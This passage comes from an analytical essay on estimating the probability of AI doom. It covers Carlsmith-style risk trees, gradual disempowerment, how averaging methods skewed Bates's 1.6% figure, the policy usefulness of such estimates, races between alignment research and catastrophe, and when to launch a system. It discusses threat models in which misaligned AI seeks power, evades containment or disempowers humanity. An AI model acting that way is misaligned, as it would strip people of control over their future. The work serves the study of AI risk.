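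The result depends heavily on the 10%, which is largely an ethical judgement. MacAskill thinks that a society like ours without its worst faults might still be far below the best feasible future. Someone who thinks such a society would already achieve 90% of what is possible gets the opposite result, because with Surviving at 80%, removing the risk to survival gains 18 points, while perfecting the surviving futures gains only 8. MacAskill also counts permanent disempowerment among the near-worthless futures, which is open to question for the same reason. If comfortable life under AI rule has half the value of the best future, it belongs under Flourishing, and the probability of Surviving is higher than he assumes.

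### Whether the value of the future has two peaks

Two end states describe the future well if nearly all possible futures are either almost worthless or almost perfect. A graph of probability against value would then have two peaks. Suppose that, on a value scale from 0 to 100, half the probability lies between 0 and 5 and half between 95 and 100. Any threshold for doom between 5 and 95 then gives a P(doom) of 50%. If the probability is instead spread evenly from 0 to 100, a threshold of 10 gives a P(doom) of 10% and a threshold of 60 gives 60%. The exact definition of doom therefore matters much less if the distribution has two peaks.

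The argument for two peaks is that a superintelligent AI able to reshape the world and protect its goals from change would push the future a long way in whatever direction those goals lead. If it cares about people, it can remove most obstacles to a good life, but if its goals are even slightly wrong, very little of value may be left. Yudkowsky defended the lower peak in a comment under Aaronson and Barak's essay. He said that an AI could be fatal without having one simple goal, such as making paperclips. If it had thousands of desires, and a tenth of them required using up all the nearby galaxies, he argued, the best way to satisfy them would still almost certainly not include happy humans.

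Barak answered that hardly any human has a goal that would require using up even the Earth. People have learned to preserve other species partly because they can't predict what they will need. He expects an AI would have the same reason for caution, since it can't see far into the future either. If he is right, many futures with misaligned AI would fall well above the bottom of the scale.

The personal essay *Why I do not have a strongly bimodal prediction of the distribution* gives further reasons to expect outcomes in the middle. Its author thinks weaker AI systems will change the world, and probably make it more resilient, before any system is strong enough to disempower humanity. An AI could be superhuman at mathematics without being superhuman at everything else, and people may be able to trade with AI systems. The author also thinks alignment may be fairly easy, but doubts that humanity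 will use it to pursue anything as ambitious as the best possible future. The result would be a compromise among many parties, as the world is now.

MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse give a different reason to doubt the upper peak. They treat the value of the future as a product of several factors, so a serious failure in any one loses most of the value. A future that scores 70% on each of five factors has only 17% of the greatest possible value. High total values would be rare unless society deliberately aimed for a near-best future, or the few people aiming for one could bargain with everyone else.

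Part of this dispute is about the scale. Futures with aligned AI form a peak at the top if a peaceful and wealthy human society scores 95, but they sit near extinction at the bottom if it scores only 5 because vastly better futures are possible. The first scale seems more natural for someone who cares mainly about people alive today and their grandchildren, and for them two end states may be a good enough approximation. Even on that scale, comfortable disempowerment and slow decay fall somewhere in the middle, and the arguments for two peaks don't show that these outcomes are unlikely.

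### Losses that build up gradually

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh contrasts "decisive" with "accumulative" risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and overt, such as a takeover by uncontrollable superintelligence. In an accumulative one, smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and economic disruption, interact and wear down society's resilience. A shock that society could once have absorbed then causes a collapse from which it can't recover. Vredenburgh's banking comparison describes the same pattern.

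*Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues, argues that people could permanently lose their influence without a final shock or any AI attempting a coup. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so both have reasons to serve people's interests. As AI takes over this work, those reasons weaken, and formal controls such as voting and consumer choice may weaken too. The changes reinforce one another because economic power influences politics and culture, which in turn shape the economy. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* quotes the paper's description of the risk as arising from interactions between several systems, each "moving away from human influence and control".

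Carlsmith's tree would put most such futures under "no catastrophe", because it requires AI systems to seek power in ways that do great damage. A modeller who added a branch for these futures would also have to decide when the loss is complete. Suppose human influence over society's decisions could be measured and fell by 2% a year. It would drop below half its original level after 35 years and below a tenth after 114. Carlsmith's original period was about fifty years, so this decline would count as doom within that period if doom means losing half of human influence, but not if it means losing nine tenths. Models that run through time can represent the decline, but their users still need a threshold to say how likely doom is.

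Critics can reasonably doubt that the process would continue to the end. If AI systems remain obedient, people can ask them what is happening, get an honest warning and change course. Pensioners and shareholders also keep their votes and property without working, so people who are no longer economically useful don't automatically lose power. Supporters can answer that a warning doesn't remove competitive pressure, because a company or country that keeps humans in charge may fall behind one that doesn't, even if everyone dislikes the result. They can add that pensioners' rights depend on a state that still needs human workers.

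Kasirzadeh's hypothesis also requires damage to outpace repair. Suppose society has 100 units of resilience and each shock removes 10. If it rebuilds 10 units between shocks, it never collapses, but if it rebuilds only 8, it collapses at the 46th shock. So a long list of harms from AI doesn't establish the hypothesis without evidence about how quickly society recovers. Past societies have often recovered from serious crises, which counts against the hypothesis, though they recovered with institutions that depended on human work.

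Probability estimates for either hypothesis deserve little trust. Still, the hypotheses are a good reason to include an end state for lasting human decline without a takeover, because a forecaster who gives that outcome even a 10% chance would otherwise have to count that 10% as "no doom".

### What two end states are good for

People can answer a question about one broad outcome, but probably no one can give sensible probabilities for more than sixty futures, or for the 2,048 possible combinations of answers to eleven yes-or-no questions. Longer lists can also distort the totals. Tversky and Koehler's work suggests that people would give a higher P(doom) if doom were divided into ten vivid scenarios while survival was left as one.

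Something similar may have happened in AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Respondents who were asked the general question about extinction or disempowerment gave a mean answer of 16.2%. Another group, asked about the same outcome caused by human inability to control advanced AI, gave a mean of 19.4%. The general question includes that case, so the second probability can't be higher than the first. The difference is modest, but it suggests that a more specific description can raise an estimate even when it should lower it.

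A simple question is also much easier to reuse than one with a dozen classes. AI Impacts has asked about extinction or disempowerment in several surveys, and the organisers of a public event at Harvard adapted the question for their audience. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports an average answer of 50.5% before the event, about three times that of the AI researchers surveyed in 2023. The comparison is imperfect because people chose to attend the event and the wording differed slightly.

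Broad classes can also be enough to decide what to do. Better security at AI companies and better tests for hidden goals would probably reduce the risk of both extinction and disempowerment by AI, so a funder of that work may not need separate estimates. A funder of underground shelters does need them, because shelters might help some people survive a disaster but would do little to keep humanity in control. P(doom) is less useful for deciding how fast AI should progress. In the latest survey, 34% of the researchers said they would be most optimistic if AI progressed faster than it does today over the next five years, and 34% said they would be most optimistic if it progressed more slowly. Their answers probably depend on what they expect from futures without doom as well as on the risk of doom.

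A forecaster can keep most of these advantages by asking for the broad probability before dividing it. For example, a respondent who gives 10% to extinction or permanent disempowerment can then say that extinction accounts for 30% of that, or 3% overall. The parts will add up to the original 10% however many scenarios the questions describe. The respondent can also divide "no doom" into good and poor futures if the policies being compared would change the balance between them.

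## Uncertainty about the branch probabilities

Once a forecaster has chosen the steps and end states of a tree, she has to put a probability on each branch, and she may have little confidence in her numbers. Uncertainty about the numbers put into a model is called parameter uncertainty. It differs from structural uncertainty, which concerns the events and connections the model should contain, such as whether it is missing a route to catastrophe.

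Two bags of marbles illustrate what it means to be unsure of a probability. Half the marbles in the first bag are red. The second bag is equally likely to hold 10% or 90% red marbles. The probability of drawing red is 50% from either bag. But if you draw a red marble from each and put it back, the probability that the next one is red stays at 50% for the first bag and rises to 82% for the second. Doubt about the second bag's contents affects how much you should revise the probability after new evidence, even though it doesn't change the probability of the first draw.

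Two people can both give humanity a 50% chance of surviving advanced AI for different reasons. One thinks that the outcome depends on luck that no research could foresee. The other thinks that alignment is either easy, with a 99% chance of survival, or very hard, with a 1% chance. Research into the difficulty of alignment could greatly change the second person's estimate but would hardly change the first person's. Their answers would be identical in a survey that collects only one number from each person.

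Disagreement among experts is different from the uncertainty of any one expert. Carlsmith expressed his own uncertainty by trying low and high values for his premises. His reviewers' totals ranged from almost zero to 77%, but the reviewers at both ends may have been quite confident. Experts could also all say 10% and all be very unsure. A reader who doesn't know whom to believe can turn the experts' disagreement into her own uncertainty by giving each expert a probability of being right, but she can't determine those probabilities from the spread of answers.

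### From the Fermi paradox to AI risk

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk* (2022), Alex Bates, a health economist who first wrote under the pseudonym Froolow, claimed that parameter uncertainty makes a low risk from AI much more likely than people think. Bates borrowed a method from a paper about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle that we see no sign of other civilisations even though the galaxy has so many stars. People often estimate the number of civilisations with the Drake equation, which multiplies seven factors, such as the rate at which stars form and the fraction of suitable planets that develop life.

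In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox* (2018), Sandberg, Drexler and Ord argued that the paradox comes from using a single number for each factor. In their simplest example, nine factors multiply to give the probability of a civilisation at any one star. If each factor is exactly 0.1, the probability is one in a billion, so the expected number of civilisations in a galaxy of 100 billion stars is 100. The chance that the galaxy has none is about 4 in 10⁴⁴. If each factor is instead equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2, the expected number is still 100, but the chance of an empty galaxy is 21%.

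"Dissolving the Fermi Paradox" also collected published estimates of the factors in the Drake equation, then repeatedly drew one estimate at random for each factor and multiplied the draws. The mean result was 53 million civilisations in the galaxy and the median was 100, but 30% of the results were below one. Anyone who accepts the published estimates should therefore not be surprised by an empty galaxy.

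Bates did the same with a version of Carlsmith's tree. Bates entered the essay in a contest run by the Future Fund, a grant-maker. The contest asked about the risk from out-of-control artificial general intelligence (AGI), assuming somebody builds it, so Bates dropped the premise about timelines and the 2070 deadline, and added a question about whether people would deliberately set an AI to cause human extinction. Forty-two readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten and of two forums, LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, answered the survey, and 14 of them described themselves as at least marginally expert. Bates changed answers of 0% and 100% to 1% and 99%, because the calculation could not handle complete certainty.

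Averaging the answers to each question and multiplying the averages gave 18.7%. Bates then built 5,000 synthetic chains by multiplying one respondent's answer to the first question by another's answer to the second, and so on. About half of the chains were below 3%, while about 5% were 50% or more. The headline figure, a geometric mean of odds, was 1.6%. Bates concluded that we more likely than not live in a world where the risk is below 3%.

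Bates's explanation is that a high probability in a chain cannot offset a low one. Four steps at 60% and one at 10% multiply to 1.3%, and adding a sixth step at 100% leaves that unchanged. The essay later won a $25,000 third prize in a 2023 Open Philanthropy contest, though Open Philanthropy noted that the judges did not endorse every argument in the winning entries.

### Why the mean doesn't fall

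The arithmetic about low draws is right, but it doesn't lower the probability of catastrophe. The covariance formula for two events also holds for two uncertain probabilities, X and Y:

E[XY] = E[X] × E[Y] + Cov(X,Y)

If the uncertainties are independent, the covariance is zero and the mean of the product equals the product of the means. This holds for any number of steps and any amount of uncertainty.

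Suppose an outcome requires six steps, and the probability of each step is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, independently of the others. The mean for each step is 0.5, so the mean probability of the outcome is 0.5⁶, or 1.56%. In the median case, three steps have a probability of 0.1 and three have a probability of 0.9, so the probability of the outcome is 0.1³ × 0.9³, or 0.07%.

| Steps at 0.9 | Share of cases | Probability that all six steps happen | Contribution to the mean, in percentage points |
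|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.6% | 53% | 0.830 |
| 5 | 9.4% | 5.9% | 0.554 |
| 4 | 23.4% | 0.66% | 0.154 |
| 3 | 31.3% | 0.07% | 0.023 |
| 2 or fewer | 34.4% | under 0.01% | 0.002 |

The risk is below the mean in 89% of the 64 cases. The one case where every step has a probability of 0.9 accounts for more than half of the mean.

A bet shows why expected-value decisions should use the mean rather than the median. Suppose there are six bags like the second one above, and a ticket pays $1,000 if you draw red from all six. The ticket is worth $15.63 on average, but someone who used the median would value it at 73 cents. If she sold tickets for $1 each, with fresh bags for every game, she would lose about $14.60 per ticket in the long run. The probability of drawing six reds is the same if she plays only once. Similarly, if a catastrophe would cost L and its probability p is uncertain, the expected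 loss is the average of p × L, which is L times the mean of p.

Bates's figures match the formula's prediction. The arithmetic means for the six questions multiply to 9.74%, and the arithmetic mean of the 5,000 randomly drawn chains was 9.65%, so the sampling barely changed the mean. The apparent fall from 18.7% to 1.6% came from changes in the method of averaging. The 18.7% came from taking the geometric mean of odds for each question and then multiplying, while the 1.6% came from multiplying first and then taking the geometric mean of odds.

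The odds of an event with probability p are p/(1 − p). The geometric mean of n odds is the nth root of their product, which can then be converted back to a probability. A commenter on the essay gave an example in which this method gives the wrong probability. One coin is fair, and another lands heads either 2% or 98% of the time, with equal probability. You win if both land heads, so your chance is either 1% or 49%. The true probability of winning is the average, 25%, but the geometric mean of odds gives about 9%. If you would gain $80 by winning and lose $20 otherwise, the bet is worth $5 on average. Anyone who used 9% would expect to lose $11 and turn it down.

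The headline figure of 1.6% also conflicts with the distribution behind it. Another commenter noted that Bates gave a 7.6% chance to worlds with a risk above 35%. Those worlds alone contribute at least 0.076 × 0.35, or about 2.7%, to the total probability of catastrophe.

The case for pooling odds is stronger when combining the considered opinions of several forecasters. If everyone multiplies their odds by the same factor in response to new evidence, the geometric mean changes by that factor too, so the group updates as one rational person would. One commenter said that pooling odds had also beaten simple averages in two large tests on real forecasts. But an advocate of the method, quoted in the same discussion, recommends the ordinary mean for models with mutually exclusive assumptions. Bates's chains are much closer to that case, because the essay treats them as different worlds we might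 live in, and few if any of them match the opinion of an actual respondent. Bates replied that the preference for pooled odds was weak and that the distribution mattered more than any average.

The argument about aliens still holds despite this criticism, because it concerns a whole galaxy rather than a single star. All 100 billion stars in the example share the same unknown factors. If the factors are low, they are low for every star, which is why uncertainty makes an empty galaxy so much more likely. For one particular star, the probability of a civilisation is one in a billion with or without the uncertainty. A tree of AI outcomes is like the single star, because the steps either all happen or they don't.

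### What the median and the distribution are good for

The median is useful for predicting whether an estimate will rise or fall. In the six-step example, learning the true probabilities would lower the 1.56% estimate in 89% of cases and raise it in the other 11%, sometimes to 53%.

Bates used a house with possibly faulty wiring to explain why this matters. The average risk of fire is 10% a year, but a builder says the risk is 50% if a bad electrician named Smith did the wiring and 1% otherwise. These figures imply about an 18% chance that Smith did it. Suppose a fire would cost $300,000, and rewiring would cost $40,000 and prevent a fire this year. An owner who knows only the average expects to lose $30,000, so she leaves the wiring alone. If she can find out who did the work, she rewires only if Smith did it, and her expected cost falls to about $9,800. The information is worth about $20,000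 to her. It would be worth nothing if the risk were 10% regardless of who did the wiring.

Bates's strongest practical suggestion is that research on containing a misaligned AI could be very valuable. In the simulations, the dangerous worlds differed from the safe ones especially in their answers about whether such an AI could gain enough power to disempower humanity. Respondents who called themselves experts put the chance that humanity would fail to contain it at about three in four, while the others put it at about one in two. This difference accounted for almost all of the gap between the two groups' totals. Even so, the uncertainty gives no reason to lower today's estimate.

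The median isn't a safe guide to the level of risk, because it depends on how the modeller frames the question. *A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* shows this by reversing Carlsmith's tree, so that survival, rather than catastrophe, requires six things to happen. If each has a probability of exactly 0.5, the risk of catastrophe is 98.4%. If each probability could instead be 0.1 or 0.9, the mean risk stays at 98.4%, but the median rises to 99.93%. In Carlsmith's original framing, the same uncertainty lowers the median risk.

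### Mixing the respondents' answers

The formula for the mean requires the steps to be independent, and a synthetic chain makes them independent by combining different people's answers. One commenter imagined two experts, Aida and Bjorn. Aida gives each of the six steps 10%, which multiplies out to one in a million. Bjorn gives each 99%, which multiplies out to 94%. A reader who trusts them equally should put the risk at 47%. If she mixes their answers at random, most chains contain some of each person's numbers, and the mean falls to 2.6%. Using the right kind of average doesn't correct this, because the mixing has removed the covariance between steps.

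Bates called this the strongest objection to applying the method to AI. Another commenter suggested testing it by multiplying each respondent's own six answers and comparing the products with the synthetic chains.

| | Geometric mean of odds | Simple mean |
|---|---|---|
| Answers mixed | 1.6% | 9.6% |
| Respondents kept whole | 2.3% | 17.3% |

Bates took the comparison to mean that mixing might have lowered the result by about half, and thought that tolerable when the uncertainty covers a factor of ten or more. That is a fair reading of the effect of mixing, but the choice of average matters more. Even without mixing, using the geometric mean of odds instead of the simple mean reduces the figure from 17.3% to 2.3%. The 17.3% is only slightly below the original 18.7%, and it is close to the Future Fund's own estimate of 15%.

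The rise in the simple mean from 9.6% to 17.3% suggests that respondents who gave high answers to some questions tended to give high answers to others. Missing answers may account for a little of it, because a synthetic chain skips the blanks. As with Carlsmith's reviewers, this pattern doesn't show that the events themselves depend on one another. Some respondents may be pessimistic about every question for no good reason, in which case mixing removes an error. Others may believe in a common cause, such as very rapid AI progress, that would make several steps more likely together, in which case mixing discards part of their argument. The answers alone can't distinguish these explanations. The comparison also doesn't make 17.3% a reliable estimate of the risk, since it comes from a few dozen readers of three websites where people worry about AI unusually often.

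The geometric mean was also sensitive to a few extreme answers. When Bates removed the highest and lowest 10% of answers to each question, it rose from 1.6% to about 7%. The conclusion depends heavily on the most confident optimists in a small survey, so it seems a poor reason for anyone to change their mind.

### Fitting a curve to the reviewers' opinions

The Analytica model of Carlsmith's argument samples from a smooth curve for each premise, whereas Bates sampled individual answers. The model converts the reviewers' probabilities to log odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). It then assumes that the log odds follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, centred on the median reviewer and with the same spread as the reviewers' answers. Converted back to probabilities, the sampled values always lie between 0 and 1. The program draws a probability for each of the six premises, multiplies them together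 and repeats this many times.

In the resulting distribution, about 10% of opinions put the risk above 17%, and about 5% put it above 27%. These percentages describe the fitted curve, not the twelve reviewers, two of whom (Kokotajlo and Soares) gave totals above 27%. The curve probably understates the high end because the model draws each premise independently, which again splits up the answers of people who are pessimistic about every premise.

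The model can also add uncertainty to one person's estimate. When the modellers start from Carlsmith's 5% and increase the uncertainty about each premise, the median risk falls to about 0.75%. The mean falls only very slightly, and it does so because they hold each premise's median fixed, not its mean. They call the apparent fall in risk an illusion and recommend using the mean for decisions.

Uncertainty about the six probabilities doesn't account for the possibility that the six premises are the wrong ones. The modellers therefore let users combine the detailed model with "outside view" arguments, which compare AI to broader classes of events. One is that advanced AI resembles a new species, which might displace humans as humans displaced other animals. Others are based on the poor record of past predictions of catastrophe or of revolutionary technology. That record may be partly due to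 "sleepwalk bias", the tendency to forget that people who hear a warning may act on it.

Users rate how strongly these comparisons support catastrophe, from 0 to 1, and decide how much weight to give them. If the detailed model gives 5% with a weight of 3 and the comparisons give 1% with a weight of 1, the weighted average is 4%. Participants in a workshop on the model preferred equal weights, which would make the average 3%. Averaging at least stops a user from treating one tree as certainly correct. But the weights are guesses too, and it is hard to know what rating a comparison with extinct animals deserves.

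### Whether such numbers should guide policy

Princeton computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* that governments should not use these estimates at all. They accept that forecasts of existential risk may be useful to researchers and companies. But a government has to justify burdensome restrictions, such as limits on releasing AI models openly, to people who reasonably disagree, and they think no existing estimate is well enough supported for that.

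They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past accidents involving similar drivers, but nothing in the past is similar enough to extinction caused by AI. Scientists can sometimes use a theory. For example, astronomers have observed thousands of small asteroid impacts and can use physics to estimate how often large ones occur, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI progress and government. That leaves personal judgement, which varies widely. In a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A quarter of the experts gave 12% or more, and a quarter of the superforecasters gave almost zero. *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, by the blogger titotal, adds that an estimate based on deaths from AI so far would probably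 be very low, but would apply only to present technology.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a good record on other questions doesn't show which forecasters to trust, because ordinary scores barely penalise people who exaggerate small risks. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same, except when it is below 1%, and then says 1%. If the true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, you would need around a hundred million forecasts to be fairly sure of telling the two forecasters apart by the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what happened.

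They go too far when they call such exaggeration undetectable. In their example, the events to which the second forecaster gives 1% have an average probability of 0.5%. Among 2,000 such events, about 10 would happen instead of the predicted 20, so someone who checked only the lowest forecasts would become suspicious. But nobody has a forecasting record on thousands of rare events similar enough to an AI takeover to be relevant.

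Narayanan and Kapoor give several reasons why the estimates may be too high. People who believe that AI is extremely powerful are more likely to study it, and worried people are more likely to take up forecasting. Narayanan and Kapoor also object that scoring rules reward a person with a wide range of beliefs for reporting the mean, when the median may be closer to what we think of as her true belief. This objection contains the same mistake as the 1.6% figure. The mean is the right probability for a single event, so rewarding it doesn't inflate the risk estimate.

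The Doom Debates podcast episode *P(Doom) Estimates Shouldn't Inform Policy??* (2024) accuses them of misunderstanding the basics of Bayesian reasoning. This seems unfair, because they agree that one can in principle assign a probability to a unique event. They object that too little evidence supports these particular probabilities.

Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, gives a more useful reply in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She points out that words such as "negligible" also express an estimate, but a vaguer one. Narayanan and Kapoor themselves say that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, and she asks by how much. One of their readers objected similarly that if the risk is so uncertain, they can't be confident about the effect of restrictions either.

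Hickman also finds it useful to see how a forecast changes over time. In mid-December 2021, Metaculus forecasters gave a 34% chance that Russia would invade Ukraine before 2023. The forecast rose to 45% by late January and 70% by 11 February, two weeks before the invasion. The example shows that numbers can be useful without a clear reference class. However, wars are much more common than AI takeovers, and the question had an answer within months.

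In another of her examples, a sceptic puts the risk from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-aided cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the risk estimate to one in a thousand. Hickman calls this a tenfold increase, but it is a thousandfold. The sceptic's estimates are also inconsistent, because today's probability must equal the average of the probabilities the sceptic might hold later, weighted by their likelihood. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000 today. Hickman perhaps meant that the sceptic would move to one in 100,000, which would be a tenfold increase and consistent. The slip supports her case for using numbers, since readers could not have found it if she had written "very unlikely" and "unlikely".

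Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that would help across a wide range of risk estimates, and a break-even calculation can identify some of them. Suppose a government values avoiding a catastrophe at $100 trillion, and a safety measure would remove a tenth of the risk. If the measure costs $10 billion, it is worthwhile when the risk is above 0.1%. The median superforecaster and the median AI expert in the tournament would both support it, although their risk estimates differ by a factor of eight. If the measure costs $1 trillion, the risk has to be above 10%, and only the more worried experts would support it. The government then has to decide whose probability to trust, and doing nothing amounts to trusting the lower estimates.

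## Timing, order and feedback

Carlsmith's tree assigns a probability to each of six things happening by 2070, but doesn't model when they happen. It therefore doesn't distinguish between researchers solving alignment a year before the first dangerous systems appear and solving it a year after. It also gives each step a single probability for the whole period, although a serious failure may be much more likely in some decades than in others. Carlsmith allowed for people learning from accidents when he chose the probabilities for later steps, but readers can't see how much this affected them or work out how a particular accident should change them.

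### Which event comes first

Statisticians call events competing risks when the first to happen prevents the others. A patient who dies of heart disease, for example, can't later die of cancer. Similarly, a complete solution to alignment would prevent a catastrophe from misaligned AI, and such a catastrophe would end the search for a solution.

Suppose that dangerous AI exists, that it causes a catastrophe at a constant rate c per year, and that researchers find a permanent solution at a constant rate a. The probability that neither has happened by time t is e^(−(c+a)t). For a catastrophe to come first at time t, neither event can have happened before then. Adding up over all times gives:

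P(catastrophe first) = ∫₀^∞ c × e^(−(c+a)t) dt = c/(c + a)

If c is 2% and a is 8%, the risk is 20%. Doubling both rates leaves it at 20%, because the total risk depends only on their ratio. The risk by a fixed date also depends on the size of the rates. At the original rates, 12.6 of the 20 percentage points fall in the first ten years and the rest later.

Now suppose that researchers start ten years before dangerous AI exists. The chance that they still have no solution when it arrives is e^(−0.8), or 45%. The race begins only in that case, so the risk is 45% of 20%, or about 9%.

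These results depend on assumptions that the short formula hides. The table changes some of them.

| Assumption | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Both rates constant, no head start | 20% |
| Ten-year head start | 9% |
| Ten-year head start, but research goes at half speed until dangerous AI exists | 13% |
| No head start, and the solution removes only 90% of the yearly danger (risk over a century) | 33% |
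| No head start, and a is equally likely to be 0 or 16% | 56% |

The last row has the same average rate of progress as the first, but nearly three times the risk. In half of cases a is 0, so nothing ever stops the catastrophe, and the 16% rate in the other half doesn't lower the risk enough to offset this. Uncertainty about a rate in a race can therefore raise the average risk a great deal, unlike uncertainty about independent steps in a chain.

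The formula also assumes that the two processes are unrelated and that everybody adopts the solution at once. A burst of AI progress could speed up both the danger and the research, and a careless company might ignore a solution that cost it money.

### Bates's race

Bates, the health economist who mixed survey respondents' answers to Carlsmith's questions, entered a second model in Open Philanthropy's 2023 contest. This model turns the tree into a race between three processes. In the first, an AI that people can't control passes through Carlsmith's steps to a catastrophe. In the second, researchers solve alignment so completely that the risk from uncontrolled AI falls to zero. The third covers other disasters, such as a pandemic, a permanent totalitarian government, or people deliberately using AI to kill or subjugate everyone else.

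Each step has a probability and takes some time. Bates drew the dates at random from the survey answers but fixed the probabilities at the survey's averages, so that any change in the result would come from the timing. A program then simulated the processes thousands of times and recorded which one finished first. Every run assumed that somebody invents the technology before 2070.

The median respondent expected a catastrophe, if one came, between 2054 and 2057, depending on how Bates asked the question, and expected alignment to be solved in 2060. In a model that used only these medians, alignment would always come a few years too late. But about a fifth of the answers put alignment before catastrophe, and if the model drew dates from the full range of answers, alignment would come first in some runs.

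Adding timing to the model lowered the estimated risk of an uncontrolled-AI catastrophe from 9.8% to 6.7%. Part of this drop came from cases where another disaster happened first, so humanity's total risk fell by less. In another test, moving the invention of AI from 2024 to 2070 roughly halved the risk, because researchers had longer to work.

The model's main weakness, as Bates acknowledges, is that it assumes alignment arrives in one step and works perfectly, whereas real progress would probably come in parts and leave some risk. Assuming a perfect solution makes the race look too favourable to humanity, but partial progress might help early. The risk fell further in an exploratory version where people could also avoid disaster by developing a test that showed whether a system was aligned before they trusted it with anything dangerous. Bates also notes that money or expertise might limit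 alignment research more than time does, and that the model leaves out governments speeding up or slowing down the work.

The survey has other problems. Some questions were ambiguous, and Bates took a missing date for alignment to mean that the respondent thought alignment was impossible. Respondents may also have allowed for successful research when they estimated the chance of a catastrophe. If so, modelling the race subtracts the same possibility twice, and some of the fall from 9.8% to 6.7% is an error. The result is still good evidence that timing can matter, though it gives a poor estimate of the size of the effect.

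In a different model, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum for the Future Fund's contest, the risk of an existential catastrophe from misaligned AI is 1.68% (±1.25 percentage points) by 2070 and 6.53% (±4.32 percentage points) by 2100. The modeller recalculates a network of linked probabilities for each year, with inputs that rise over time. For example, the chance that a workable design for artificial general intelligence exists reaches 65% in 2070, and the chance that such a system would be in a position to do enough damage reaches 20%.

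The risk nearly quadruples between the two dates because two probabilities each roughly double. The chance that somebody has built the technology rises from 32% to 58%, and the risk if somebody has built it rises from 5.3% to 11.2%. Most of the inputs behind the second increase are the modeller's own guesses about trends.

The danger rises with later dates in the forum model and falls in Bates's. The forum model's probabilities change with time, but it has no race in which a process could finish and end the danger, and nothing that happens in one year affects the next. Bates assumes that the technology arrives by 2070, so Bates's 6.7% should be compared with the forum model's 5.3% rather than its 1.68%. The two figures are close, but both models borrow from Carlsmith, so their agreement is weak support for either.

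### Waiting in order to learn

None of these models includes a decision-maker who can change plans in response to new evidence. A decision tree can include one by placing a choice after the evidence arrives. To find the best plan, one starts with the last choice, finds the best action for each thing the decision-maker might have learned, and then moves back to the earlier choice.

Suppose a laboratory has a finished AI system that is dangerous with probability 0.2. Launching a safe system now is worth 100, launching a dangerous one is worth −300, and never launching is worth 0. Waiting a year reduces the value of a safe launch to 90 but lets the laboratory test the system first. A dangerous system fails the test 90% of the time, and a safe one 10%.

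The last choice comes after the test:

| Test result | Probability | Chance that the system is dangerous | Expected value of launching | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 74% | 2.7% | 79.5 | Launch |
| Fail | 26% | 69% | −180 | Don't launch |

Waiting is therefore worth 0.74 × 79.5 + 0.26 × 0, or 58.8. Launching now is worth 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × (−300), or 20, so the laboratory should wait.

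Leaving the later choice out of the tree reverses the recommendation. If the laboratory will launch after a year whatever the test shows, waiting is worth 0.8 × 90 + 0.2 × (−300), or 12, which is less than the 20 from launching now. Waiting helps in this example only because the laboratory can cancel the launch, since the delay itself doesn't make the system any safer.

That freedom may be limited in practice. If there is a probability f that investors or rivals would push the laboratory into launching after a failed test, waiting is worth 58.8 − 46.8f, which is still better than launching now unless f is above 83%. A rival that might launch first is a more serious problem. Suppose the rival's system is dangerous with probability 0.4, which makes its launch worth −60. Waiting is then better only if the rival has less than a 33% chance of launching during the year.

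### How long to wait

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) examines the choice of a launch date in more detail, considering only the interests of people alive today. He compares superintelligence to a risky operation for a fatal disease, since nearly all of these people will die within decades if nothing changes. In his simplest model, they have an average of 40 years left without superintelligence. If the launch goes well, medicine keeps everyone's yearly risk of death at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching at once then raises average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%, since even a 3% chance of living 1,400 years gives an average of 42 years, which is more than 40.

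The patient can also wait for a better surgeon. Let m₀ be the yearly death rate before the launch (1/40) and m₁ the rate after a successful one (1/1,400). The risk that the launch kills everyone starts at p₀ and falls at a constant rate r as safety research advances. Expected remaining life is greatest if the launch takes place at:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r)/(m₀ − m₁)]

If the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. Rearranging the formula shows that one should launch when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), wherever it started. With an initial risk of 50%, the results are:

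| Yearly fall in the risk | Best delay | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | None | 50% |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 18.6% |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.4% |
| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.0% |

The best delay before deploying AI is longest when safety research progresses at a moderate rate. If research hardly reduces the risk, more people die during the delay than the extra safety saves. If research is very fast, most of the risk reduction happens early, so a short delay is enough.

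Bostrom then considers people who care less about distant years. They should usually wait longer to launch, because most of the benefit lies far in the future. A discount rate of 3% a year lengthens the 9.4-year wait in the table to 11.3 years. If life after the launch would also be much better than life now, discounting can shorten the wait instead.

He also expects safety research to speed up once a system that could be launched exists, because researchers can then study it directly, and to slow down after they have made the easiest gains. In many of his scenarios, the best plan, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", is to build such a system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before launching it.

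One version replaces the launch date with a policy, as in the laboratory example. The decision-maker doesn't know the system's risk and treats seven values from 1% to 99% as equally likely. Each time research cuts the risk by another fifth, the system takes a test, which it fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers it to 24% and a failure raises it to 64%. Under the best policy, the decision-maker launches early after a run of passes and waits after failures.

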